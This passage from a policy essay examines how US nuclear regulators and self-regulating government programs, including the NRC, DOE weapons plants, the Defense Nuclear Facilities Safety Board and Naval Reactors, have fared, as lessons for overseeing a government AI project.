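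The argument is sound in principle, because an agency that looks only at the risks of a technology will sometimes forbid things that would have saved lives. The same could happen with AI. How much of the American nuclear slump was the NRC's fault is less clear. Utilities stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Stricter rules after the accident did make plants slower and more expensive to build. But the NRC approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and they opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, mostly because of construction problems.

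### A new mission statement

President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, a law to speed up nuclear power, on July 9, 2024. According to a paper by the NRC's lawyers, the act gave the agency a year to add to its mission statement that licensing should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a pronuclear research group, treats advancing those benefits as the law's purpose.

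The commissioners disagreed about how much this changed the NRC's role. Christopher Hanson, then the agency's chairman, argued in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* (2025) that its legal role had not changed. An early draft of the bill would have amended the 1974 Act itself, but Congress dropped the idea. A ban on unnecessary limits also implies that some limits are necessary. Hanson added that the agency could not lawfully weigh a reactor's benefits, since it had to license any reactor that met its requirements.

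The winning text came from two of his colleagues, David Wright and Bradley Crowell. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-24-0083* calls the law "a clear message" to modernize. The NRC (2025) announced the new statement on January 24, four days after President Trump took office. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* compares it with the old one, in which the NRC's mission was to license and regulate nuclear energy to give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection." The new mission is to protect the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of the technology, "for the benefit of society and the environment."

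The mission statement does not give the agency a dual mandate, because the 1974 Act is still in force and "enabling" is weaker than promoting. Hanson's own draft also used "enabling". But he had a point about the statement's ending, since an official who wants to approve a doubtful reactor can now cite the benefits to society as part of the agency's mission.

### The 2025 order and the dismissal of Hanson

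Trump went much further on May 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14300. In it, he blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without regard for how this caution harmed the country. The order set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to power AI, and gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. It also told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to reconsider the assumption that radiation has no safe threshold, which Gofman and Tamplin had used. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the job Congress took away from the regulators in 1974.

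On June 13, 2025, Trump fired Hanson, who was by then an ordinary commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the 1974 Act requires. Hanson said the firing was contrary to law and precedent. A White House spokeswoman answered that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction."

The remaining commissioners have carried out much of the order:

- In July 2026, as Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported, the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules.
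- On October 22 it finished a rule on reactors that DOE or the Pentagon has already tested. Companies can use the results when they apply for a commercial license.
- On October 30, Newsroom America reported, it shortened the hearings in which opponents can contest a license. Most should now take about a year, and the simplest about six months.
- On November 12 it announced that its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, would concentrate on new designs and on issues that matter most for safety.

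Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the chairmen of the NRC and the advisory committee supporting the last change. It makes sense not to have experts review each new copy of a familiar reactor. But in 1966 this committee found that a meltdown might breach the containment in larger versions of an ordinary reactor type. Whether the committee would catch such a problem today depends on who decides which issues matter for safety.

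Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, responded to the 2025 order by saying that the nuclear industry itself would fail if the country did not make safety a priority. Schlesinger had told the industry something similar in 1971.

### Reactors outside the NRC's licensing

A second order, signed the same day, let some private reactors bypass the NRC entirely by directing DOE to authorize test reactors under its own powers. In August 2025 the department chose eleven projects, most of them small. The legal argument is that these reactors are for research. But the 1974 Act requires an NRC license for a demonstration reactor meant to prove a design's commercial worth, and the NRC's October rule uses the term "demonstration reactors" for those tested by DOE and the Pentagon. Research is hard to separate from commercial demonstration, since almost any experiment with a new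 design will give its builder commercially useful information.

In January 2026 NPR reported that DOE had also rewritten more than a dozen of its safety and security orders for these projects and shared them with the companies without publishing them. The new versions were hundreds of pages shorter. They loosened protections for groundwater and raised the radiation dose that triggers an accident investigation. DOE said that cutting unnecessary rules would encourage innovation without making the reactors less safe. Hanson replied that relaxing standards in secret was a poor way to earn the public's trust.

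The administration has a fair case for testing under DOE. Small reactors contain much less radioactive material than power stations, and the department's laboratories have decades of experience with experimental ones. A company that has run a reactor can also give the NRC better evidence than one that has only simulated it. But DOE wants these reactors to succeed, and while they are under its authority it both promotes them and judges their safety, as the AEC once did for private reactors on a larger scale.

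Much depends on how closely the NRC checks the results. In Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the agency promises to evaluate each commercial project independently. Applicants must still meet all its requirements and identify any differences from the test reactor that could affect safety. But E&E News reported in July 2025 that an official from the administration's cost-cutting team had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" such designs.

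### Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson's dismissal looked unlawful at the time, but a year later the Supreme Court removed most of the legal basis for objecting to it. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had fired from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), citing his priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which independent agencies had relied.

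Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, and that officials who enforce the law use that power on his behalf. They must therefore answer to him, which in Roberts's view they do only if he can fire them. Voters can then hold the president responsible for what those officials do. The majority added that officials whom the president cannot control often end up serving Congress instead. The AEC's history gives that claim some support, since the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy often pushed for reactors even harder than the AEC did.

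Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies the president would now control, and nuclear energy among the subjects Congress had deliberately kept at a distance from party politics.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counted writing binding rules and deciding cases against private parties as executive power. The NRC does both, so the president can probably remove its commissioners without cause. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition," something few other agencies could claim.

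How much this matters depends on whether the threat of dismissal changes what commissioners do. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes the Harvard law professor Jody Freeman on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which in Trump's first term resisted his efforts to favor coal. Trump had appointed four of its five members, but he could not fire them for disagreeing. Freeman doubts that the commission would resist him again.

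Congress could still require more than a simple majority of commissioners for important decisions, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, so that the president's party could not act alone. This would make it harder to approve a dangerous reactor, but also harder to shut one down. Congress could also take powers away from agencies it no longer trusts.

If Congress created a commission that could order a government AI project to stop, the president who ran the project could probably fire the commissioners. The Court left room for limits on firing officials who exercise no executive power, such as the members of a purely advisory board. But such a board could only warn that a model was dangerous, and the president could ignore the warning.

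## Nuclear weapons plants that stayed under their owner's supervision

After the 1974 split, the NRC regulated private power reactors, while DOE and its predecessor continued to judge the safety of the weapons plants they owned. Few other cases allow such a close comparison of the two arrangements within one technology and one country, though the weapons plants differed from power stations in age, purpose and the kind of work done there.

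### Fires and leaking drums at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, 16 miles northwest of downtown Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb parts from 1952 to 1989. Private contractors ran it for the government. Plutonium shavings can catch fire by themselves in air, so workers handled the metal in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls.

In September 1957, a glovebox fire at Rocky Flats broke through a building's air filters. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats*, part of a study sponsored by Colorado's health department, puts the highest dose outside the plant at about 1.3 millirems, less than a hundredth of the yearly limit that Gofman and Tamplin attacked. But the estimate of how much plutonium escaped is uncertain by a factor of about 100. Researchers in a later phase of the state's study estimated a far larger release, but still found only a small cancer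 risk for any one person.

The May 1969 fire started in oily rags and spread through a building containing 7,641 pounds of plutonium, according to *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*. Firefighters stopped it before it burned through the roof. Edward Giller, a senior AEC official, told Congress the next year that the fire had come close to contaminating hundreds of square miles.

The AEC then installed sprinklers and more firewalls, and required plutonium work to be done in inert gas. It could have done this after the 1957 fire. Engineers had a good reason to keep water away from plutonium, because water can help start a chain reaction, but that reason did not apply to firewalls.

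Waste drums at the plant were also leaking radioactive material onto an open field. According to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, the leak was discovered in 1959 but not admitted until 1970, when wind was spreading contaminated soil across the Denver area. In 1973 Colorado's health department, rather than the AEC, discovered tritium from the plant in the water supply of nearby Broomfield.

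During these years the plant won one safety award after another. In 1961 the AEC gave it a trophy for nearly 15 million hours of work without a disabling injury, and in 1985 its employees celebrated 25 million continuous safe hours. Injuries that keep people off work are easier to track than a slow leak into a field. The contractors' pay gave them little reason to look for leaks, because the government covered their costs, protected them from most financial risks and based their profit on subjective ratings of their performance.

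### The raid and the guilty plea

DOE's own safety appraisal of Rocky Flats in 1988 was highly critical, so an agency that supervises itself can at least find problems. On June 6, 1989, about 80 armed agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the plant with a search warrant. NTI's *When the FBI Raided a U.S. Nuclear Facility* calls this the only time one US government agency has raided another. Plutonium work stopped that November because of safety violations. DOE later disclosed that 28 kilograms of plutonium had collected in the plant's exhaust ducts, more than four times the amount in the Nagasaki bomb.

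Rockwell International, the contractor since 1975, pleaded guilty in 1992 to five felonies and five misdemeanors and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors charged no individuals. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that by August 1991 the grand jury wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from DOE, but prosecutors had already been negotiating a plea for nine months. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) described "a culture of criminal misconduct" in pursuit of corporate bonuses and accused DOE employees of continuing to break environmental laws.

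A House subcommittee thought the Justice Department had been too soft. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reports that the lead trial attorney in Denver had favored a fine of $20 million to $30 million and guilty pleas from some individuals. Justice Department attorneys in Washington at first thought $1 million to $6 million might be enough.

The prosecutors had a reasonable defense, and a former Justice Department lawyer who worked on the case disputes the criticism in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*. The fine was much closer to Denver's figure than to Washington's. The most sensational allegation, that the plant had secretly burned waste at night, proved unfounded. Grand jurors also hear only the prosecution's evidence. But because the case was settled, no trial examined what DOE's managers had known and approved.

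### Why the EPA could not sue the Department of Energy

In the 1980s the Justice Department held that the EPA could not sue another federal agency, although it could sue a private polluter. The department argued that courts decide disputes between genuine opponents, which two agencies under the same president are not. The Justice Department also represents both agencies, so its lawyers would have had to argue against each other. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* rests on a similar view of the presidency.

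The remaining option was negotiation. In a statement to Congress, the Department of Justice described itself as an "intermediary" that had helped arrange cleanup agreements, including one that Colorado, the EPA and DOE signed for Rocky Flats in 1986. Under such a system, the polluting agency has to agree to the terms. In 1989, three years after that agreement, EPA agents returned to Rocky Flats with the FBI.

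States do not answer to the president, but sovereign immunity bars them, like anyone else, from suing the federal government unless Congress has clearly consented. For years DOE argued that the hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants at all. A federal judge in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984.

Ohio tested the limits of that consent by suing over Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati that had released hundreds of thousands of pounds of uranium dust. DOE learned in 1981 that uranium had reached nearby private wells, but families who drank from them were not told until 1984. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly consented to fines for past violations of the hazardous waste and clean water laws. Ohio could still get a court order and seek fines if DOE disobeyed it, but without the threat of fines for earlier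 violations, DOE had little reason to comply before a court ordered it to.

Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992, which let states fine federal agencies under the hazardous waste law and let the EPA issue orders against them. An agency can take its objections to the head of the EPA before an order becomes final. The act did not change the clean water law. The hazardous waste law also does not cover purely radioactive material, so DOE kept control of the hazard that most distinguishes a weapons plant from a chemical factory.

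Fines also hurt a government agency less than a company. A company's owners lose money when it is fined, but DOE pays with taxpayers' money, which Congress can replace. The main effects on DOE are probably embarrassment and a smaller budget for that year.

### What the cleanup costs

The Fernald cleanup cost about $4.4 billion and ended in 2006. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s and has about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, many of which have leaked. DOE estimated in 2025 that finishing the cleanup there would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion.

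The cleanup of Rocky Flats was initially estimated to take 65 years and $36 billion, but the contractor finished in 2005 for about $7 billion. *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006), a report by Congress's investigative office, the GAO, gives several reasons, including limited contamination and the contractor's financial incentive to finish quickly and safely. Once the plant had stopped making bomb parts, safety no longer competed with production, and officials could measure progress by the buildings and waste removed.

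### How fair the comparison is

No private American power reactor has left contamination on the scale of Hanford's, but much of the difference is due to factors other than who regulated them. The government built Hanford during a world war and did much of the damage before 1975, when modern environmental laws were new or did not yet exist. Hanford's work was also messier because it dissolved fuel in acid to extract plutonium, whereas a power reactor normally keeps its radioactive waste inside solid fuel.

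Private plants that did similar chemical work had a poor record too. One at West Valley, New York, reprocessed fuel under an AEC license for six years and left taxpayers with most of the cleanup bill. An accident in 1986 killed a worker at the Sequoyah Fuels uranium plant in Oklahoma, which the NRC licensed. In 1991 the NRC ordered the plant to shut over contamination that the plant's managers had known about. Outside regulation had not prevented the contamination, but it let someone other than the owner close the plant.

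A fairer comparison is between DOE's own reactors and private ones. DOE ran reactors at Hanford and at Savannah River in South Carolina to make material for weapons, and none had the kind of containment that the NRC required at power stations. A National Academy of Sciences committee found in 1987 that DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems. That year DOE cut the power of the Savannah River reactors by about half because of doubts about their emergency cooling. The AEC had imposed emergency cooling rules on private reactors 16 years earlier, in 1971. The age of the government's reactors explains why they had no modern containment, but it does little to excuse the delay on emergency cooling.

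### A safety board without the power to give orders

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988, but the law did not end self-regulation. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the law's description of the board's role, which is to advise the secretary of energy "as operator and regulator" of the plants.

The board is supposed to have five expert members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its staff inspect plants and read internal safety documents. If they find a serious problem, the board can issue a formal recommendation after considering the risk and whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. The secretary's reply is public, and if the secretary accepts the recommendation, DOE has to produce a plan to carry it out. The board cannot fine anyone or stop any work.

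Advice can still matter, and in 1990 the board became well known for its recommendations on restarting Rocky Flats. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992) reports that the plant still had significant safety issues to resolve more than two years after plutonium work stopped. The plant never resumed making bomb parts, though mainly because the Cold War ended and President Bush canceled the warhead that needed them.

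In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the plutonium building in Los Alamos, New Mexico, could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the dose in DOE's guideline. DOE accepted the recommendation, removed flammable material and moved plutonium into stronger containers. DOE might have done some of this without the warning, but it had been running the building under its own supervision for decades.

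DOE later rejected a 2019 recommendation from the board about the Savannah River plants that handle tritium for weapons. The board could only ask for yearly progress reports, and DOE missed the one due in April 2026.

Some of the board's weakness has been its own fault. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), earlier reviews found that the board had become less effective largely because its members got on badly, but it has since fixed most of the problems those reviews identified.

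### The case for an outside regulator

In 1995 a DOE advisory committee recommended that outside agencies regulate nearly all safety at the department's nuclear facilities. The committee took the contamination and the cost of cleaning it up as proof that self-regulation had failed. It wanted either the NRC or a strengthened safety board to regulate nuclear safety, and the Labor Department's safety agency to protect workers from ordinary hazards.

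Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced in December 1996 that she would ask Congress to transfer the work to the NRC over about ten years. Her successor, Federico Peña, chose to test the idea first. NRC staff then inspected three sites as if they were going to license them: a research laboratory in Berkeley, California; a radiochemical center at Oak Ridge; and a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River.

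The NRC concluded that it could regulate such facilities with few changes to them or to its rules. DOE looked at the same pilots, decided that the benefits did not justify the cost and disruption, and dropped the plan in 1999. The safety board had also opposed outside regulation of weapons plants, arguing in 1998 that the existing arrangement worked.

DOE was right that the evidence was limited. None of the three sites was a weapons factory, and the NRC had little experience with assembling nuclear explosives. But this was also a reason to run a more demanding pilot. DOE was deciding whether to give up its own authority, and few people in Congress felt any urgency because most weapons production had stopped by the late 1990s.

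A larger change had meanwhile gone smoothly. The government owned two plants in Kentucky and Ohio that enriched uranium, originally for weapons. DOE leased them to a new government corporation, and in 1997 the NRC took over their safety regulation while they kept running. So an outside regulator can take over safety regulation of old, government-owned nuclear plants, at least when they are making fuel for sale rather than bombs.

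### The 2018 order on access

The board can advise but not enforce, so it depends on access to information. In 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, in which it claimed the right to decide what the board needed to see and restricted the board's access to draft documents. Congress responded with a law for fiscal year 2020 that limited the energy secretary's power to deny the board's staff access and made clear that the board could see internal deliberations. In 2022 DOE and the board signed an agreement on how access would work.

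The same law did the board some harm. It stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Presidents had often been slow to fill seats, and any delay would now leave a vacancy.

### One member left in 2026

The board needs three members for a quorum, which it lost when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025 (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The acting chairman's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). The Spokesman-Review cites a GAO warning that the board would be unable to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. The board's staff can still inspect and advise, but the secretary has no duty to respond publicly to informal advice.

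In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that DOE had not denied it any information in the previous six months. On March 10, 2026, two senior DOE officials sent a memorandum to the managers of the weapons sites. The officials described the board as "an advisory agency" with no enforcement power, forbade staff to share draft safety standards and told them to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority.

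The memorandum is right that the board cannot give orders and that the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from its work. But in a letter of April 29, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) pointed out that the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board, not the secretary, considers necessary. The same law forbids the board to publish deliberative information that DOE gives it, which would make little sense if DOE could withhold all such information. At least on drafts, the board has a much stronger argument, but it can enforce the law only by complaining to Congress.

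In July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight explicit refusals of access by the Department of Energy (DOE) in six months and called its problems with access the most significant in its history. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, the Board could not review the electrical testers used on the weapons. Stray electricity in a nuclear explosive can be very dangerous. DOE also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from its basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, because the reviews were for internal use.

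All this came as DOE was increasing weapons production and rewriting its safety rules. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 internal directives and canceled four. DOE says it wants to judge contractors by results rather than by whether they follow procedures. This approach worked well in the Rocky Flats cleanup, where the result was easy to see, but the plant's injury-free hours had earlier been a poor measure of its safety. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), legislators asked DOE's inspector general to find out whether contractors had drafted any of the changes and whether anyone had assessed the risks.

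The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing held in November, blamed the White House for nominating too few members to the board. Outsiders can also learn much less about the plants than before. The board used to publish its inspectors' weekly reports, but it has stopped while it and DOE review what is too sensitive to release, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

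## The US Navy's reactor program

DOE and the Navy jointly run the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, or Naval Reactors, which has supervised itself with much better results than the weapons plants. It designs the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers, writes their safety rules, and enforces them. It reports no reactor accident since the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. Its record is the strongest evidence that a state can safely regulate a dangerous technology it owns.

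### The record and who keeps it

At the end of 2025 the Navy had 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear carriers and three moored training ships. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted 97 working reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation by December 2024. A later version of its standard publicity text, printed in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, gives a total of more than 7,700 reactor-years. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) says the ships have traveled more than 179 million miles.

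Radiation doses in the program are very low. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that the average dose in 2025 was 0.006 rem for people on ships and at bases and 0.009 rem for shipyard workers. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) gives an average of 0.005 rem at the program's DOE laboratories and training reactors. The annual limit is 5 rem, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The program adopted that limit in 1967, seven years before the AEC did.

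These authors all work for the program, and an outsider would find some of their choices hard to accept. The program has widened its definition of a radiological "incident" to include smaller and smaller mistakes. This is good practice, but it means that nobody can use the number of incidents to tell whether safety has improved. Since 2023 the program has also left veterans' new claims for radiation injury out of its main table, because it considers the awards unjustified. According to a footnote, veterans filed 1,640 claims in 2025 and won 128. The program may well be right about the science, since 89 percent of the claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem. But a regulator would be unlikely to let a private company decide which claims against itself to count.

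Regulators outside the Navy have checked some of its monitoring results. When the Navy closed its Charleston and Mare Island shipyards in 1996, the EPA and the states did their own surveys and agreed that the sites were clean. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that workers had to remove about as much radioactivity from each site as a household smoke detector contains. The EPA's harbor surveys also matched the Navy's, but its latest reports date from 2005, though some states still take samples.

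A record with no accidents also proves less than it seems to. By the calculation that the AEC's contractor used in the 1960s, 7,700 reactor-years without an accident show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below 3/7,700, or about 1 in 2,600 per reactor-year. With 97 reactors, that would still allow an accident every 26 years or so. American power stations have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one large meltdown, at Three Mile Island. At that rate the Navy would expect about 1.5 meltdowns in 7,700 reactor-years, and its chance of having none would be

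e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22.

If the partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor counts too, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The Navy's reactors are therefore probably safer than civilian ones have been, but the number of accidents alone isn't enough evidence to be sure.

### One director, two departments

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program from the late 1940s until 1982, holding one post in the Navy and another in the AEC and its successors. Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed as Rickover left, preserved this arrangement (Reagan Library 1982). It requires one person to head the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and that person must have technical experience with naval reactors. The president approves the appointment, which lasts eight years. The secretaries of energy and the Navy can end or extend it only if they both agree.

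Congress later wrote the order into law. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) says that the order "shall remain in force until changed by law," so a president cannot cancel it alone. The director's long term protects against an impatient admiral or a single hostile secretary, but much less against a determined president, who can replace both secretaries.

The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for a reactor from the first research to its disposal, and for choosing and training its operators. Any problem caused by a careless design therefore falls to the same organization that designed it. Fleet commanders decide where a submarine goes, but the director's staff judge whether its reactor and crew are fit to operate. So the program regulates itself as a designer, but is closer to an outside regulator for the officers who want the ship at sea.

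Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, and his successors have continued the practice. When GAO (1991) reviewed the training reactors on land, a shift supervisor there needed a technical degree and at least five years of training, with repeated written and oral examinations. The NRC required a high school diploma and four years of experience and training for the same job at a power station.

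The program also makes it hard for local managers to keep a problem to themselves. Each shipyard has a DOE representative who reports to the director and has at least one assistant whose only job is to check radiological work and ships. Technicians must stop work if they see it being done in a way that could cause a radiological mistake. In one month of 1989, inspectors at the program's Idaho site recorded 199 radiological deficiencies, nearly all of them minor.

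### Outside reviews

Naval Reactors is exempt from NRC licensing and from review by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but it has asked outsiders to review its designs. The AEC's regulatory staff or its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the early training reactors, and the NRC has reviewed later designs and modifications. The program modified one reactor after the NRC worried that it might release too much radiation in an accident. Another reactor, in Idaho, did not directly meet the NRC's rules on distance from the public, but the NRC accepted it because very few people lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate.

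These reviews are much better than nothing, but the program chooses to ask for them, and the NRC has no license to revoke because it never issued one.

GAO's 1991 review is the most thorough public check on the program. Mike Synar, a House subcommittee chairman, requested it after people alleged unsafe conditions at the Knolls laboratory in New York. GAO wrote to more than 4,000 Knolls employees and subcontractors and offered to meet them outside working hours. It also read over 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the training reactors. Typical reports described blown fuses, loose wires and students who pulled the wrong switch. In 247 reactor-years, none of the training reactors had suffered an accident that damaged its fuel.

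GAO found no basis for the claims of unsafe conditions. In testimony that April, GAO said it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE" after so many hearings about the department's problems. But its review covered laboratories and land-based reactors, not the ships, and is now 35 years old.

The review also found that the program had handled asbestos less well. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at a site in New York worked in air that contained more of it than federal standards allowed. Mueller and colleagues describe a later Johns Hopkins University study of 372,047 workers at shipyards that serviced nuclear ships. The researchers found no evidence that radiation had harmed the workers' health, but asbestos-related diseases were more common among them than in the general population. The researchers suspected that most of the exposure came in the early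 years, when people understood asbestos less well.

### *Thresher* and *Scorpion*

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines. *Thresher* sank off New England on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard, and *Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores on May 22, 1968, with 99. Neither sinking counts as a reactor accident, because the term covers damage to the reactor's fuel or a release of radioactivity from it. Surveys up to 1998 found no sign that either reactor's fuel had leaked, according to Mueller and colleagues. Sediment near the wrecks contained a little radioactive cobalt from the cooling water, with less than a tenth of the radioactivity that occurs there naturally.

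Nobody has established why *Scorpion* sank. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a pipe had probably burst in *Thresher*'s engine room and that the spray had disabled electrical equipment, which made the reactor shut down. The shutdown protected the reactor but left the submarine without enough power to drive to the surface. The system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks also failed. The Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

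If the court was right, *Thresher*'s reactor worked as its designers intended, and this contributed to the deaths of everyone aboard. Leaving the loss out of a count of reactor accidents is fair, but that count is too narrow to measure whether the whole system was safe.

### Rickover's leadership

WTOP's *America 250* (2026) credits the record to Rickover's insistence on engineering discipline. He shaped the program, but the Navy has run nuclear ships for 44 years without him, compared with 27 years under him. His successors, who all came up through the program he built, have helped keep his methods in use.

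The Navy program's strict standards and training worked less well elsewhere. Milton Shaw had worked for Rickover and brought Rickover's demanding quality standards to the AEC, but he let its research on emergency cooling fall behind. The operators on duty at Three Mile Island had trained in the nuclear Navy, where they learned never to let the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, fill up completely. Fear of filling it helped persuade them to cut back the emergency cooling while the core was losing water. Strict standards and well-trained people are evidently not enough if their organization has other priorities or prepares them for the wrong accident.

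### A narrow technology and a generous budget

Nearly all the Navy's reactors have used pressurized water to carry heat away from the core. The Navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* but replaced it with a water-cooled one by 1960, while the AEC was still backing the sodium-cooled Fermi reactor. Since then engineers have improved a design they know well. The first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles and current ones last more than a million, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*. This long experience must explain much of the Navy's safety record. But familiar technology doesn't guarantee safety, since the reactor in the Three Mile Island accident was also cooled by pressurized water.

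Money also helps. GAO's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* (1992) found that a day of nuclear labor at the Puget Sound shipyard cost 25 percent more than a day of other labor, and overhead about 60 percent more, because the work was complex and needed specially trained people. A program under pressure to save money might have cut these costs. But the weapons plants also had large budgets, and they spent them mostly on production.

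Even Naval Reactors has put off safety work that did not affect the fleet. Its four DOE sites need an estimated $6.5 billion of cleanup, according to GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026). At pre-2018 funding levels, the program would have needed more than a century to finish the job alone. DOE's cleanup office has now taken over most of the demolition and expects to finish by 2035. The cost is tiny compared with Hanford's, but the program left old buildings standing for decades while it kept its working reactors in excellent condition.

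### Crews who live beside the reactor

Submarine crews live close to their reactors, and Rickover went on the first sea trials of nearly every nuclear ship. Sharing the danger gives people strong reasons to care about safety, but it has not been enough to prevent accidents in other programs. In 1961, an Army reactor accident in Idaho killed three operators who were working on top of the reactor, and a reactor accident on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed several of its crew.

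The Navy's interest as a customer is probably more important. A reactor that breaks down leaves a warship without propulsion, perhaps during a war, so the people who want more from the reactor also want it to be reliable. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, much of the safety effort also produces a result that the Navy can see. The Navy also needs foreign governments to let its ships into port. American nuclear ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and a serious accident could close many of them to these ships. These incentives did little to protect the shipyard workers who breathed asbestos, because their illnesses came decades later and did not stop a ship from sailing.

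### Whether secrecy hides faults

A large accident would be hard to hide, because thousands of sailors and shipyard workers would know about it and states could detect radioactivity in the harbors. Smaller faults would be easier to hide, since most information about the reactors is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes a review of what should stay classified, in which senior staff from the program's own laboratories did the first round.

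GAO looked for signs that officials were using secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Among thousands of classified documents, it found 11 that it thought did not need to be classified, including a report about an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. The program's reviewers then agreed to declassify six of the 11 and loosen the restrictions on two more. GAO concluded that officials were not singling out bad news to classify, but it thought the secrecy had added to public mistrust.

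The program has also missed some faults. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 it announced that it was expelling at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at its Charleston training site. The cheating had gone unnoticed for about seven years. The Navy disclosed both cases and punished people for them, but they show that staff can fake the tests and records the program relies on. An outside regulator might have caught the cheating sooner.

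### What a government AI project could copy

The investigators of NASA's *Columbia* accident cited Naval Reactors as an example to follow, and a government AI project could copy much of it, including a director with technical expertise and a long term, rigorous staff selection, and a duty to report small faults. It could also ask outside experts to review its designs, and it would probably have plenty of money and secrecy. But its technology would change within months, before anyone had gained much experience with the previous version or agreed on what a safe design looks like. The people in danger would mostly live far from the project and have no part in running it. Perhaps the most important difference is that a reactor in poor condition is of little use to the Navy, whereas a dangerous AI model might do everything its owners wanted until it caused a disaster.

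## NASA's two shuttle accidents

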